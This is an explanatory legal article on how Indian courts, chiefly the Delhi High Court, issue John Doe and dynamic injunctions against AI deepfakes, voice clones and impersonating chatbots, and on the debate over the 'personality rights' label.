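# John Doe and dynamic injunctions against AI impersonation

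## What these orders are and where they came from

Since 2023, Indian courts, especially the Delhi High Court, have been ordering unidentified people to stop using AI to imitate real people. The orders are injunctions, which require someone to do something or stop doing it, and a court can punish a breach as contempt. Most of the people who seek them are film actors. They complain of deepfakes, which are images, sound or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Often the same suit also targets T-shirts, fake accounts and, more recently, chatbots. Indian courts treat all of these complaints as matters of personality rights, their umbrella term for a person's claims over the use of their name, face, voice and manner.

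No single statute sets out these rights. The lawyer Daksha Kumar explained in NDTV's *What Are Personality Rights And Why Is Bollywood Going To Court* that judges have built them mainly from the constitutional right to privacy and from passing off, an old civil wrong used to sue over fake endorsements. Verma (2026) found in *Borrowed Clothes* that a film, cricket or television star brought a personality rights complaint to the Delhi court in nearly every week of 2026.

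### One order, clause by clause

Anil Kapoor has acted in over a hundred films, and audiences outside India know him from *Slumdog Millionaire*. On 20 September 2023, Justice Prathiba M. Singh admitted his suit and granted an injunction in the same order, *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2023).

Kapoor had sued 21 defendants. One firm had allegedly taken fees by advertising him as a motivational speaker. Others sold masks, keychains and posters with his face, or ringtones with his voice. Three internet addresses used his name without his consent. Two complaints were directly about AI. An account called Refaceshorts had made deepfakes showing him as the actress Katrina Kaif, and a man called Shahid SK had used AI to depict him as Disney characters. The last defendant was "John Doe(s)", the usual name in English-speaking courts for a party nobody can identify. Against the John Does,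 Kapoor offered only a list of 44 links to individual pages, videos or listings.

Before setting out her orders, Singh wrote one paragraph on AI. She said that freely available tools now let any user imitate any celebrity, and she was clearly most troubled by the pornographic results. She accepted that news, satire and genuine criticism of famous people are protected speech, but held that the protection ends where a use tarnishes or endangers the person's identity.

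The broadest part of the order applied to the people and firms Kapoor could name. Singh restrained defendants 1 to 16, and anyone acting for them, from using Kapoor's name, likeness, voice or any other aspect of his persona for merchandise or ringtones, and from misusing them with AI, machine learning, deepfakes, face morphing or GIFs. The order forbids such misuse "either for monetary gains or otherwise", but then ties it to videos and photographs made "for commercial purposes", so it is hard to tell whether it covers a free deepfake made as a joke.

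The order against the John Does was much narrower. They had to stop spreading the videos at the 44 links, and "all ISPs" (internet service providers) had to take those links down at once. Singh did not forbid the John Does from making anything new, so a stranger who generated a new Kapoor deepfake and posted it at a new address would have broken neither clause. Fourteen of the listed links are Amazon or eBay listings, fifteen are YouTube Shorts, and two lead to pornographic sites. One Amazon sticker appears twice. Kapoor had not sued Amazon, eBay or YouTube, and internet providers do not store those sites' pages, so they could not take them down. They could only stop their own customers from reaching them.

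The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and the Department of Telecommunications can instruct internet providers to block links. Singh made both of them defendants on the spot and told them to issue blocking orders for the listed links and for "any other links" that might carry pornographic videos of Kapoor. The instruction about other links was the only part of her order that covered material not yet found, and she did not say who should find or check it.

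The domain registrars, the companies that sell and manage internet addresses, had to lock the three addresses containing Kapoor's name, tell him within a week who had registered them, and then transfer them to him for the usual charges.

Lawyers would call this an interim, ex parte, John Doe order. It was interim because the judge made it before trial, to hold the position until the court decides the case. At that stage she considered only whether Kapoor had a case on its face, whether he or the defendants stood to lose more from her decision, and whether he would suffer irreparable harm. It was ex parte because she decided after hearing one side. Lawyers for the government and the registrar GoDaddy were present, but nobody spoke for those who had made the images or sold the mugs. It was a John Doe order because it also binds unidentified people, whom Indian courts often call Ashok Kumar.

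A dynamic injunction is an order that the plaintiff can have extended to new links or mirror sites without a new lawsuit. A dynamic+ injunction also covers material created after the order. In Kapoor's order, only the clause on pornographic links was dynamic. Delhi judges developed dynamic injunctions against piracy, and the number of defendants can grow fast. In one suit against pirate websites before the Delhi High Court (2024), the plaintiffs had added defendants numbered 47 to 1,023 by the end of April 2024.

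Kapoor's suit is a fair example of how early orders change as a case proceeds. Seven months later, in a second order in *Anil Kapoor v. Simply Life India & Ors* (2024), Justice Sanjeev Narula found that ten defendants had not filed a defence within the 120-day maximum. They included Refaceshorts, one of the two makers of AI imitations. So he gave Kapoor a decree, the final judgment in an Indian civil suit, with a permanent injunction against all ten. Kapoor waived damages and costs. But Narula also withdrew the transfer of the three internet addresses, calling it "an inadvertent error", because the people who had registered them had never had a chance to answer. A clothes shop told him that it had never uploaded the picture for which Kapoor had sued it. The other maker of AI imitations, Shahid SK, who was sued over the Disney characters, had not appeared at all. Narula put that claim off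 to the next hearing because he thought that fake images made with AI needed the court's consideration.

### How an imitation reaches its audience

An AI imitation involves more parties than a fake T-shirt, which has a seller and a warehouse. How the imitation can be traced depends a good deal on how it was made.

Face-swapping software converts a photograph of the victim into numbers that represent the identity of the face. It then redraws every frame of an existing video so that the face matches those numbers but keeps the original pose, expression and lighting. One clear photograph can be enough. The Katrina Kaif clips in Kapoor's suit were probably made this way.

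Voice cloning works similarly with sound. A model trained on many speakers picks up the character of one voice from a short recording, and can then read any text in that voice or turn another person's singing into it. The singer Arijit Singh sued over this in the Bombay High Court in *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP and Ors* (2024).

Fully generated video needs no original footage. A model refines random noise, step by step, into frames that match a written description, often guided by a few pictures of the person. In a 2026 suit, the Delhi High Court recorded a complaint by Akira Desai, also known as Akira Nandan, that someone had posted a roughly hour-long film on YouTube with an AI version of him in the lead and advertised it as the world's first global AI movie.

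A chatbot persona is a language model given a name, a biography and a way of talking, and instructed to answer as that person. Some also have a picture or a cloned voice. These personas are harder for courts to deal with than swapped faces, cloned voices and generated films, which are files. When someone posts a file, it has a link that a judge can list. A chatbot's page has a link too, but the chatbot writes new replies in each private conversation, and those replies have no public address.

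All four travel along the same chain:

model developer → tool → user → platform → viewer

The model developer trains the model. The tool is the website or app through which people use the model. The same company may train the model and run the tool, or two different companies may, and the word "developer" covers both roles. The user types the prompt or uploads the photograph. The platform hosts or indexes what users post. Indian law calls the platform an intermediary and gives it a safe harbour, which protects it from liability for its users' posts as long as it meets certain conditions. The viewer sees what is posted.

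Almost the whole chain appears in one recent suit, which Khushi Kapoor, an actor and Anil Kapoor's niece, brought in August 2026. In *Khushi Kapoor v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe & Ors* (2026), the defendants were:

- unknown persons, for posters and AI-made obscene images
- whoever runs a Facebook page in her name with some 567,000 followers
- SeaArt, a Hong Kong company whose site generates images from text prompts and had a results page for her name
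- JanitorAI, an American company whose site hosted chatbots posing as her
- Meta, Google, X, Pinterest and Reddit
- the owner of a stock-photo site
- the same two government bodies as in 2023

On 12 August 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh restrained the unknown persons, the Facebook page's operator, SeaArt, JanitorAI and the stock-photo company from exploiting Khushi Kapoor's identity, with or without AI. At that stage, Kapoor's lawyers sought the removal of only 170 numbered links, 91 of them the stock-photo company's. Singh gave the government and the stock-photo company 36 hours to act on their shares. The five big platforms were listed as parties, but the operative paragraph gives them no directions.

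A court can act at every point of the chain except the last, though its control varies greatly from point to point. It can forbid the user to post, but someone has to identify the user first. To make that possible, the court usually orders the platform to hand over subscriber details, meaning the name, contact and login data it holds on an account. In November 2025 the Delhi High Court had the plaintiffs wait for this data and file a corrected list of parties before it would summon the people behind the accounts. Until then, a defendant may be identified only by a handle. In *Abhishek Sharma v. Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2026), a suit brought by the cricketer Abhishek Sharma, seven Facebook and Instagram accounts are listed as defendants, with Meta's office near Delhi as their address.

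The platform is the easiest party to reach because it is identifiable, has lawyers and can delete the material. A court can also have internet providers block access, usually through the two government bodies. It can restrain the company that runs an AI tool, as with SeaArt and JanitorAI, and in principle the developer of the underlying model. To reach the developer, though, a plaintiff would have to show which model made the picture, which is seldom possible from the picture itself. If the user ran a downloadable model on a home computer, no company operated the tool. The orders don't bind viewers, so copies they have saved or shared in private chats remain.

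### From cable operators to faces

Pravin Anand, Kapoor's lead lawyer in 2023, brought the John Doe order to India in 2002 to protect broadcasts of the football World Cup. The tournament had begun on 31 May, and many local cable operators were showing the matches without paying Taj Television, which held the Indian broadcasting rights for its channel Ten Sports. Shamnad Basheer, then a junior in Anand's firm, recalled in SpicyIP's *The Pure Joy (Anand) of Creativity* (2016) that he had drafted a suit against the three operators investigators had caught. Anand asked about all the others. The tournament would be over before Taj could sue them one by one, so Anand sent Basheer to look for foreign cases that let a plaintiff sue people it could not yet name. Basheer found some from the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

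The suit was *Taj Television v. Rajan Mandal*. Justice Dalveer Bhandari granted the order against named and unnamed cable operators without hearing the other side, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Streaming Websites Caught Off Side*. A later Delhi judgment, *UTV Communications v. Home Cable Network and Ors*, dates the ruling to 14 June 2002. The placeholder name John Doe became Ashok Kumar, a common Indian name. Bhandari relied on the trade's record, reasoning that cable operators had "a long history of violating copyrights", as quoted in Legal Service India's *John Doe Order And Intellectual Property Right*.

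The order was enforced in person. *Raids put a stop to stealing of Ten Sports signals in Mumbai*, a trade-press report from the time, describes a court-appointed commissioner going round the city's western suburbs with the channel's distributors and shutting down decoders. Basheer writes that a police officer in Bangalore told a luxury hotel he would confiscate the televisions in all its guest rooms, but later relented. Operators hurried to buy licences. Basheer was thrilled at the time but later became uneasy because the order had let the lawyers raid anyone they suspected. By 2016 he was likening this kind of order to Frankenstein's creature, though he was relieved that Justice Gautam Patel had begun to insist on safeguards and that recent orders required plaintiffs to list and verify every offending link.

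Courts extended these orders to films, as in the UTV case in 2011, and by 2023 to people. The 2002 argument was partly that there are too many wrongdoers, that they are hard to name, and that the harm is done before anyone can sue them individually. This applies to deepfakes as well, perhaps even more than to cable television. But the argument also relied on wrongdoing being easy to establish, since paperwork showed whether a cable operator had a licence. The same picture of a person may be an insult, a joke, a news item or a fan's tribute, and a judge who has heard only one side has to guess which. Much of the trouble with these orders since then has come from this uncertainty.

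### The turns from 2023 to November 2026

- **20 September 2023:** The Delhi High Court grants Anil Kapoor's interim order, with AI among the forbidden tools.
- **30 April 2024:** Kapoor wins a permanent injunction against ten silent defendants.
- **26 July 2024:** The Bombay High Court hears Arijit Singh's voice-cloning case and grants him interim protection.
- **September 2025:** Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan obtain interim orders in Delhi and the director Karan Johar follows, as NDTV reported.
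- **20 March 2026:** A chatbot company is the first-named defendant in the actor Sonakshi Sinha's case, which Maheshwari & Co.'s *Delhi High Court Reinforces Celebrity Rights in AI Misuse* describes.
- **11 August 2026:** Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani refuses Khushi Kapoor's sister Janhvi a dynamic injunction and the removal of fan pages, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court directs takedown of obscene content on Janhvi Kapoor*.
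- **September 2026:** The television journalist Rajat Sharma wins a permanent order against deepfakes, reported by Thyagarajan, in *Delhi High Court bars misuse of AI deepfakes*.
- **28 September 2026:** Bhambhani picks three suits to settle what personality rights cover, as Srivastava (2026) reported in *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together*.
- **October 2026:** Another judge still grants the actor Vijay Deverakonda an interim order on identified content, reported by Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor Vijay Deverakonda's Personality Rights Against AI Deepfakes*.
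- **4 November 2026:** Thapliyal (2026), in *Personality Rights Not A Single Cause Of Action*, reports Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav's view that merely using someone's identity is not unlawful.

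## Choosing the legal claim

India has no statute that creates a personality right, so a plaintiff's lawyer must first decide which legal wrong the imitation falls under. Each available claim has its own proof requirements, defences and remedy. Until the middle of 2026, most plaintiffs in Delhi could avoid this choice by pleading "personality rights" alongside several older claims, and they received one order that covered everything. Some judges now want to know which claim applies to which complaint.

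### The Auto Shankar passage

The usual starting point is *R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu*, a 1994 Supreme Court judgment. Lawyers call it the Auto Shankar case, after a convicted murderer who wrote his life story while awaiting execution. A Tamil magazine wanted to publish the story, and officials tried to stop it. The Court let the magazine print whatever the public records already contained, even without his consent.

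Along the way the judges described privacy in general terms, in a paragraph that Aakanksha Kumar, in *[Part II] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, reprints in full. They wrote that privacy is both a constitutional protection against the state and a matter of tort, the law of civil wrongs, which lets a person sue a private party for damages. They said that someone commits this tort by using a person's name or likeness without consent "for advertising or non-advertising purposes", or by publishing a person's life story without consent, even if it is flattering.

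Taken literally, that would make almost every newspaper cartoon unlawful. The Court plainly did not intend this, since it let the magazine publish. Kumar classes the passage as obiter, meaning the judges did not need it for their decision, so it carries less weight.

Later judges still relied heavily on Auto Shankar. In 1995 the Delhi High Court used it to decide for Phoolan Devi, a former bandit who objected to a film that showed her rape. In *The Many Faces of Personality Rights*, Aggarwal (2025) argues that the court stretched privacy into a power to control how others portray a person. In 2003 the same court held that a right of publicity had "evolved from the right of privacy". In 2017 nine Supreme Court judges declared privacy a fundamental right in the *Puttaswamy* case, and one of them, Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul, added that it includes control over the commercial use of one's name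 and image. Aggarwal objects that judges then applied privacy law's test of consent to disputes about merchandise, where a plaintiff would otherwise have had to show that buyers were likely to be misled. Often the plaintiff only had to show that people could recognise the celebrity.

### One cloned voice, six claims

Suppose a fraudster clones a film actor's voice from a few minutes of interviews. He then posts a video advert in which the cloned voice gives the actor's name and recommends a sham investment scheme that the actor has never heard of. The actor's lawyer has six main claims to consider.

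| Claim | What it protects | What the plaintiff must prove | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity, or commercial misappropriation | The commercial value of an identity | The plaintiff is identifiable, and the defendant used the identity for gain without consent | Injunction; damages, such as a lost licence fee |
| Passing off | Goodwill, the custom that a good name attracts | Goodwill, misrepresentation and damage | Injunction; damages or the defendant's profits |
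| Trade mark infringement | A registered name, logo or other sign | Registration, and use of the same or a similar sign in trade, usually with likely confusion | Injunction; damages or profits; destruction of labels |
| Copyright and performers' rights | A work such as a recording or photograph; a performance | Ownership of the work or performance, and unauthorised copying or use of it | Injunction; damages or profits |
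| Privacy | Private life and dignity and, in the Auto Shankar wording, name and likeness | Intrusion, disclosure or use without consent | Damages for the injury; injunction |
| Defamation | Reputation | A statement about the plaintiff, made to others, that lowers their standing; truth is a defence | Mainly damages; injunctions before trial are exceptional |

The right of **publicity** is the obvious first choice. In a 2012 case about a jeweller's advertising, the Delhi High Court defined it as "the right to control commercial use of human identity" (quoted by the legal publisher SCC Online). The fraudster used the voice to bring in money, so the actor need not show that anyone believed the advert. Courts have been inconsistent about what else a claimant must show. According to the commentary *What's in a name?*, the Madras High Court found it enough in 2015 that the public connected a film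 with the actor Shivaji Rao Gaikwad (Rajinikanth). Two years later the Delhi court refused the cricketer Gautam Gambhir an order against a restaurant that used his name. Aggarwal notes that the judge saw no confusion, harm to reputation or commercial misappropriation.

A right of publicity claim is a poor fit for a free prank. If a student clones the actor's voice to amuse friends and earns nothing from it, the actor can't show that the student gained commercially.

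**Passing off** may suit the advert even better, because the advert is meant to deceive people. The actor has a name that investors might trust, the advert misrepresents him as backing the scheme, and both his reputation and his endorsement fees may suffer. A schoolteacher whose cloned voice is used to beg her relatives for money would have much more trouble, because she probably has no goodwill in trade, even though the misrepresentation is just as clear. If a comedian labels a clip as an AI imitation, even a star may be unable to prove misrepresentation.

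Judges sometimes grant injunctions after finding only goodwill. Kumar (2026), in *[Part III] The Road Not Taken (Down)*, gives the example of the Facebook page in Khushi Kapoor's suit. Her lawyers argued that its following, roughly 28% as large as her verified Instagram one, showed how many people had mistaken the page for hers. Kumar responds that a follower count measures interest in a person. The page offered updates about Kapoor, misspelled her name and had last posted in 2023. By Kumar's reading, the judge found that the public associates Kapoor's attributes with her, then granted the injunction without dealing with misrepresentation or damage. The judge also did not ask whether the page's operator gained commercially, which a publicity claim would require.

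**Trade mark** law helps only if there is a registered mark. If the actor's name is registered, using the cloned voice to say it can infringe the mark, because the Trade Marks Act covers spoken use of words. If the registration doesn't cover financial services, the actor must show that the mark's reputation is strong enough to extend protection beyond the registered goods and services. The voice itself is harder to protect. India registers short sounds as marks, but such a mark would cover one clip, not every sentence a model could produce in that voice.

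In the Delhi High Court's *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026), the heart surgeon Devi Prasad Shetty and his hospital company combined these claims in a suit against Facebook pages and YouTube channels, several of them with health-related names. They pleaded personality rights, misappropriated goodwill and unfair trade practices. Only the company owned the registered trade marks, and a claimant without a company would often have no trade mark claim to add.

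**Copyright** is the weakest of the six for a cloned voice, although it comes up often. It protects works, and a voice is not a work. If the fraudster had pasted in a scene from one of the actor's films, copyright in that footage would normally belong to the producer. Any claim over the copying of recordings to train the voice model would usually belong to whoever owns the recordings. Performers' rights fit better, because the actor has rights in his own performances. But the clone reads a script he never performed, so the fraudster has not obviously copied any performance.

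Delhi orders have blurred the distinction between copyright and personality rights. One described the actor Allu Arjun's likeness as "copyrights of the plaintiff", which Kumar (2026) laments in *Part I: Flower Nahi, Fire*. In the suit over the hour-long AI film, the Delhi High Court recorded the plaintiff's complaint that the film infringed "the copyright of his personality", a right the Copyright Act does not recognise.

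**Privacy** is the claim that would help the schoolteacher. Under the Auto Shankar wording, she needs to show only a lack of consent, not fame or commercial use, though a judge would have to accept that a voice counts as a likeness. Privacy fits the actor rather awkwardly, because his voice is already public and the advert reveals nothing about his private life. Any damages would compensate him for distress or indignity, but his main complaint is that someone took a valuable endorsement without paying. Privacy fits a sexual deepfake far better, including one distributed for free.

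**Defamation** depends on whether the advert makes listeners think less of the actor. Those who recognise the scheme as a swindle will, but those who believe in it may, for the moment, think more of him. The bigger obstacle is getting an injunction before trial. The Supreme Court held in *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024) that judges should block a publication before trial only in exceptional cases, for instance where it is malicious or palpably false. A recording of words the actor never spoke might well meet that test, but his lawyer has to argue the point, which plaintiffs who plead personality rights generally haven't had to do.

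The choice of claim can also hurt a plaintiff. In June 2021 Justice Narula refused to halt films based on the late actor Sushant Singh Rajput. While considering irreparable loss, he remarked that the suit rested on publicity rights, not defamation, according to a later judgment on Indian Kanoon that quotes him. Money can usually make up for a lost licence fee, which weakens the case for an injunction before trial.

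Kumar lists related options, such as malicious falsehood (a civil wrong for damaging lies) and the offences of impersonation and identity theft under the Information Technology Act. The criminal offences probably describe the investment advert better than any of the six civil claims, but they depend on the police finding the fraudster.

### The case for a single label

Lawyers understandably plead one broad claim instead of choosing among six imperfect ones. When they file, they often don't know who made the clip, why, or whether it earned money, and a publicity claim depends on whether it did. A single sexual deepfake of an actress can humiliate her, damage her reputation, and earn advertising money for the site that hosts it. Requiring her to prove each injury separately while the clip is spreading seems pedantic.

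The first hearings in Abhishek Sharma's suit show how legal claims can overlap. The cricketer complained that someone had used AI to alter a photograph of him with his manager so that it gave a false impression of them. This could be treated as defamation, an invasion of privacy or an exploitation of his image. On 7 July 2026, Justice Jyoti Singh said there was "a thin line between defamation and personality rights" and that defamatory material may have an element of both, according to ANI's *Delhi HC Examines Personality Rights in Abhishek Sharma's AI Image Case* (2026).

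Two days later she said that she would order the listed links removed. Meta's lawyer agreed to take down two remaining posts, and Amazon's said the company would act once there was a court order, as reported in IANS's *Delhi HC to pass interim order protecting cricketer Abhishek Sharma's personality rights* (2026). But she would not restrain newly added defendants until they had been sent a summons, according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court issues summons in Abhishek Sharma's personality rights suit*.

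Meta had argued at the first hearing that false or unpleasant statements ordinarily fall under defamation or privacy law. Its lawyer said Sharma had come to court with about 25 links and the number had since grown to around 4,000. On that basis, he argued, platforms would have to "clean up the internet" of anything critical of a plaintiff. Meta was protecting its own interests, but the growth in links does support its concern, because a legal label with no limits gives lawyers little reason to leave a link off the list.

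Kumar has been the most persistent critic of the label "personality rights", which Kumar (2026), in *[Part I] The Road Not Taken (Down)* describes as a "salad platter" of at least six distinct claims. She finds that plaintiffs in suit after suit, whatever the facts, request nearly the same ban on using any aspect of their persona, in any medium, with any technology. She objects that someone who runs a fan page can defend herself against passing off by showing that nobody was confused, but cannot tell what she needs to disprove when the claim is "personality rights".

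She also thinks lawyers use the label to get into a particular court. They frame these suits as commercial and intellectual property disputes and value them just above the minimum for starting in the High Court. By pleading urgency, they avoid the mediation that the law otherwise requires first. They then get an early hearing and, usually, an order that nobody contests. In the actor Vivek Oberoi's suit, his lawyer withdrew for lack of instructions and nobody has appeared for him since, but the original order still stands.

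Both sides have a point, and they are largely arguing about different stages of a case. Speed matters most in the first days, when a judge is ruling on a handful of obviously fake clips. The objections matter more once the order covers thousands of links or becomes permanent. A judge could act on the clips at once and still require the plaintiff to say which claim supports each group.

### What the judges have held since August 2026

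Justice Bhambhani took roughly that approach. On 4 August he told Alakh Pandey, the founder of the online tutoring company Physics Wallah, to sort his complaints into commercial uses and sexually vulgar ones. The next day he restrained only sexually vulgar portrayals, unlicensed commercial use of Pandey's personality, and impersonation. He had already said that defamatory material belonged elsewhere.

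On 13 August he turned to a suit that Aaradhya Bachchan, the daughter of Abhishek and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, had brought in 2023, when she was a child and YouTube channels were spreading false reports about her health. Bhambhani granted nothing that day. He asked the lawyers three questions, which Kumar sets out:

1. Can a family name itself acquire a reputation and count as intellectual property, and if so, what protection does it get?
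2. When someone spreads false news about a person, does that infringe intellectual property at all, and under which right?
3. Can a court treat defamation, or another injury to reputation, as a violation of intellectual property rights?

The questions concern the basis of the whole practice, because the family had sued in the part of the court that deals with commercial and intellectual property disputes. On the family name, Kumar points out that "Bachchan" has become a byword. In the 2024 film *Jigra*, a young woman says that she will have to become Bachchan, and the English subtitle translates this as playing the hero. Kumar would let the public use the name this way but allow the family to stop commercial exploitation of their identities. For fake news, she would have the plaintiff rely on privacy, defamation, malicious falsehood or the criminal offences, unless the fake also exploits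 the person commercially. She mostly answers no to the third question, with the same exception for commercial harm.

Whether a publicity claim is available then depends largely on what "commercial" means. A false video about a child's health may earn its uploader advertising money on YouTube. If that alone makes it a publicity case, nearly anything posted on a platform that shares revenue would qualify, and the distinction Kumar wants to preserve would have little effect. If the exploitation has to be more direct, as when a cloned voice sells an investment, many of the most hurtful fakes fall outside publicity, and claimants must rely on privacy or defamation instead.

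*No blanket injunction in personality rights cases* (Srivastava) reports that Bhambhani has since grouped the suits of Janhvi Kapoor, Vivek Oberoi and the actor Meenakshi Chaudhary to consider the limits of this area of law. According to *Broad 'Personality Rights' Claims Risk Free Speech* (Thapliyal, 2026), Gautam Bhatia, the lawyer Bhambhani appointed to assist the court, has told him that a standalone claim of this kind, joined to a broad John Doe order, is unknown to the law.

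Justice Kaurav went further. The ruling that Thapliyal reported on 4 November is almost certainly his 29 October decision in *Kriti Sanon v. BBE Marketing Inc & Ors*. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*, published that day, reports the same judge and the same two central propositions. Sanon, an actor, had complained of AI-made obscene images, fake official accounts and chatbots that posed as her.

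Kaurav held that personality rights are a bundle of separate claims: publicity, privacy, passing off, defamation, and claims under the Trade Marks and Copyright Acts. Before deciding what to protect, he wrote, "the Court must ask what right is said to be infringed." He also wrote that "the mere use of a person's identity is not, by itself, unlawful". This statement is hard to reconcile with the literal wording of Auto Shankar, under which use without consent is itself a wrong.

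Kaurav also separated publicity from privacy. Actors license their faces to advertisers, and he reasoned that if publicity were just part of a fundamental right, nobody could license it and endorsement deals would have no legal basis. This seems to rest on the Indian rule that people cannot sign away their fundamental rights. It is a good reply to the view Justice Kaul took in 2017, but perhaps an incomplete one, since people also sell their life stories, which still involve privacy.

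Kaurav held that everyone has these rights, famous or not. Fame affects how much an identity is worth and the loss from its misuse. The schoolteacher whose voice was cloned can therefore still rely on these rights, even if her damages for lost commercial value would be small.

Sanon still got most of what a plaintiff would have got in 2025. Kaurav restrained impersonation, AI-made obscene images, chatbots and voice models that imitate her, and unauthorised merchandise. The differences are that he tied the removal of identified pages to findings that, on first view, the material falsely suggested an association with her, invaded her privacy or offended her dignity, and that he exempted news, criticism, satire, parody and fan expression. Plaintiffs whose complaint is clearly commercial can still get the older kind of result. Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Delhi High Court Decrees Amitabh Bachchan's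 Personality Rights Suit Against Multiple Defendants* that in early November Kaurav gave the actor a decree against several defendants over unauthorised commercial use of his name, image and voice.

Sharma's suit had passed from Singh to Kaurav, who disposed of it on 23 November. According to a report in the Gujarati newspaper Akila News (2026), Kaurav refused to treat personality rights as an all-embracing concept that lets a plaintiff combine different claims and obtain one sweeping injunction. He identified five kinds of grievance in the suit, concerning reputation, privacy, dignity, commercial value and publicity. He said that harm to reputation ordinarily belongs to defamation law, and that a fan who buys a picture or a T-shirt does not always assume that the player endorses the seller.

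Kaurav then made Singh's July order permanent. Sharma's lawyer had told him that the disputed material was already gone, and Kaurav said he was not finally deciding the underlying questions. So the clearest rejection of the single label came in a case where little remained in dispute, and the plaintiff won anyway. Lawyers will certainly quote the rejection, but it has not yet hurt a plaintiff much.

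It also does not settle the matter for other judges. In the Khushi Kapoor order of August, Singh had relied on earlier Delhi decisions as authority that a person with personality rights can obtain an injunction against unauthorised use. Judges of the same rank can keep disagreeing until a larger bench or the Supreme Court decides the question. One case has already reached the Supreme Court, where the producer of *Kala Hiran: The Battle for Legacy* has challenged an interim order that the actor Salman Khan obtained and that took down the film's teaser. Kumar recorded the petition as pending on 8 September 2026.

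## Suing people who cannot be named

A lawsuit needs a defendant, but people who make AI imitations often leave only an account name. India's Code of Civil Procedure partly allows for this by requiring the defendant's name and address only "so far as they can be ascertained". Lawyers therefore list the defendant as "John Doe" or "Ashok Kumar" and undertake to supply the details later. Supplying them takes several steps, which many plaintiffs never finish.

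### Raj Shamani's suit, step by step

Raj Shamani hosts the Indian interview podcast *Figuring Out*. His suit, CS(COMM) 1233/2025, came before Justice Manmeet Pritam Singh Arora of the Delhi High Court on 17 November 2025. Her 17-page order, *Raj Shamani & Anr. versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar & Ors* (2025), covers nearly the whole procedure.

Shamani and his production company sued 20 defendants, some of whom they could name. Three websites had offered to book him for events without his permission. A tax-filing service, a bottled-water company and a maker of dietary supplements had allegedly faked his endorsement. Defendant 1 was John Doe, whom the plaintiffs described as the unknown entities behind the infringing acts they had found on social media. Those acts included deepfake videos, chatbots that posed as Shamani, and YouTube channels that reused clips from the podcast.

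The plaintiffs also named as defendants Telegram, Meta, Google, two other platforms and the two government bodies that can have links blocked. Indian lawyers call these proforma defendants, parties included only so that the judge can give them directions. Arora sent them no summons. The platforms matter at this stage because only they know anything about the people behind the accounts. In the Delhi High Court's *Mohanlal Viswanathan Nair versus John Doe/Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026), lawyers for the Malayalam film star Mohanlal said X was made a defendant because the public could not see who ran the offending accounts.

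Next, the plaintiffs needed an exemption from mediation, which only urgent cases can skip. In *Yamini Manohar v. T.K.D. Keerthi* (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to check that the urgency is real and not a way to avoid the requirement. Arora granted the exemption in one paragraph, citing the urgency and the unknown defendants. The plaintiffs could not mediate with unknown defendants, but the exemption covered the whole suit, including the water company and the booking sites, which Shamani could have contacted first.

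Shamani's lawyer had submitted a list of links in six categories. Arora then gave Telegram, Meta and Google 72 hours to remove everything on it and to give Shamani the subscriber details of the unknown people who had posted the material. John Doe would therefore lose both his video and his anonymity before he had any chance to object.

Arora was more careful with some users. For certain accounts on the two other platforms, she ordered disclosure but no removal because she wanted to hear the users first. She also noticed that several videos were plainly identified as parody. She reasoned that their makers would have quite different defences from a company selling fake endorsements, so Shamani should sue them separately. She put off summoning four of these defendants, but in the same order told Google to hand over the details of three of them. Shamani could therefore learn who they were even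 though Arora doubted that they belonged in the suit, and she set no limit on how he could use the information.

Once the details arrived, Shamani had two weeks to file an amended list of parties with real names in place of John Doe. The joint registrar, a court officer who handles procedural steps, would then send out the summonses. A defendant has 30 days from receiving a summons to file a defence. Shamani had only email addresses for two of the companies, so Arora told the registry to serve them by email. She set the next hearing before a judge for 24 April 2026, more than five months away, and kept her interim order in force until then.

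Other judges follow a similar sequence. In September 2025 the Delhi High Court expressly allowed the director Karan Johar to sue an unknown defendant as John Doe, on condition that he amend the list of defendants after the platforms had disclosed the details. In a December 2025 suit before the same court, the plaintiff's lawyer said she had sent the papers in advance to every defendant except number 21, John Doe.

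These steps have changed little since. On the day of his first order in March 2026, Mohanlal added eleven defendants, whom the judge describes as accounts and pages on the platforms. One was a YouTube channel with an AI-generated lesson on how to clone his voice from an interview. But judges have begun to change what they will do to people who have not yet been identified. In July 2026, Justice Jyoti Singh would not restrain newly added defendants in Abhishek Sharma's suit until they had been sent a summons.

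### When the details lead nowhere

Getting uploaders' details from platforms is slow. According to Supreme Today's *Personality & Publicity Rights*, Justice Karia told Google's lawyer during a hearing in Abhishek Bachchan's suit that Google would have to supply subscriber details before the court could notify the unknown defendants, and that this would "take a lot of time". Google's lawyer suggested that once the uploaders were identified, a stern remark from the court might frighten them into deleting their material everywhere. That could work on a nervous student in India, but it would do little to deter a fraudster abroad.

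The details may also be worthless, because someone who wants to stay hidden can falsify most of them. Login records contain internet addresses, but a plaintiff then has to ask an internet or phone company which customer was using the address, and software that routes traffic through another country can make the user impossible to identify.

In the heart surgeon Devi Prasad Shetty's suit, for example, the Delhi High Court's judgment of 5 October 2026 lists three Facebook pages among the defendants: "Medicine Me", "QDD - Milano Nightlife TV", and one with a long Hindi title offering vital information to people with high blood pressure. Each entry has a personal name, two of them Russian-sounding, followed by "Address: N/A". The Milan nightlife page has no apparent connection to a Bangalore surgeon. Perhaps someone bought or hijacked it, in which case the person listed may have had nothing to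 do with the posts. For two of the YouTube channels, the list has no owner's name, only Google's address in California. Only lawyers for Meta and Google appeared for the defence.

Defendants in India can also be hard to identify reliably. In the Delhi High Court's *Ds Intellectual Properties Llp & Anr vs Abhinav Singh & Ors* (2026), an ordinary trade mark suit that did not involve AI, the plaintiffs obtained records from companies that are supposed to check their customers. The plaintiffs knew one defendant by a certain name, but the phone company Airtel's details belonged to a man with a completely different name and addresses in Bihar and Kolkata. For another defendant, the bank's details also named someone else, in a village in Maharashtra. Those men may have been the culprits using false names, or they may equally have been people whose documents somebody borrowed to open an account.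 The suit dates from 2022, and in September 2026 the heading of the judgment still had both sets of names.

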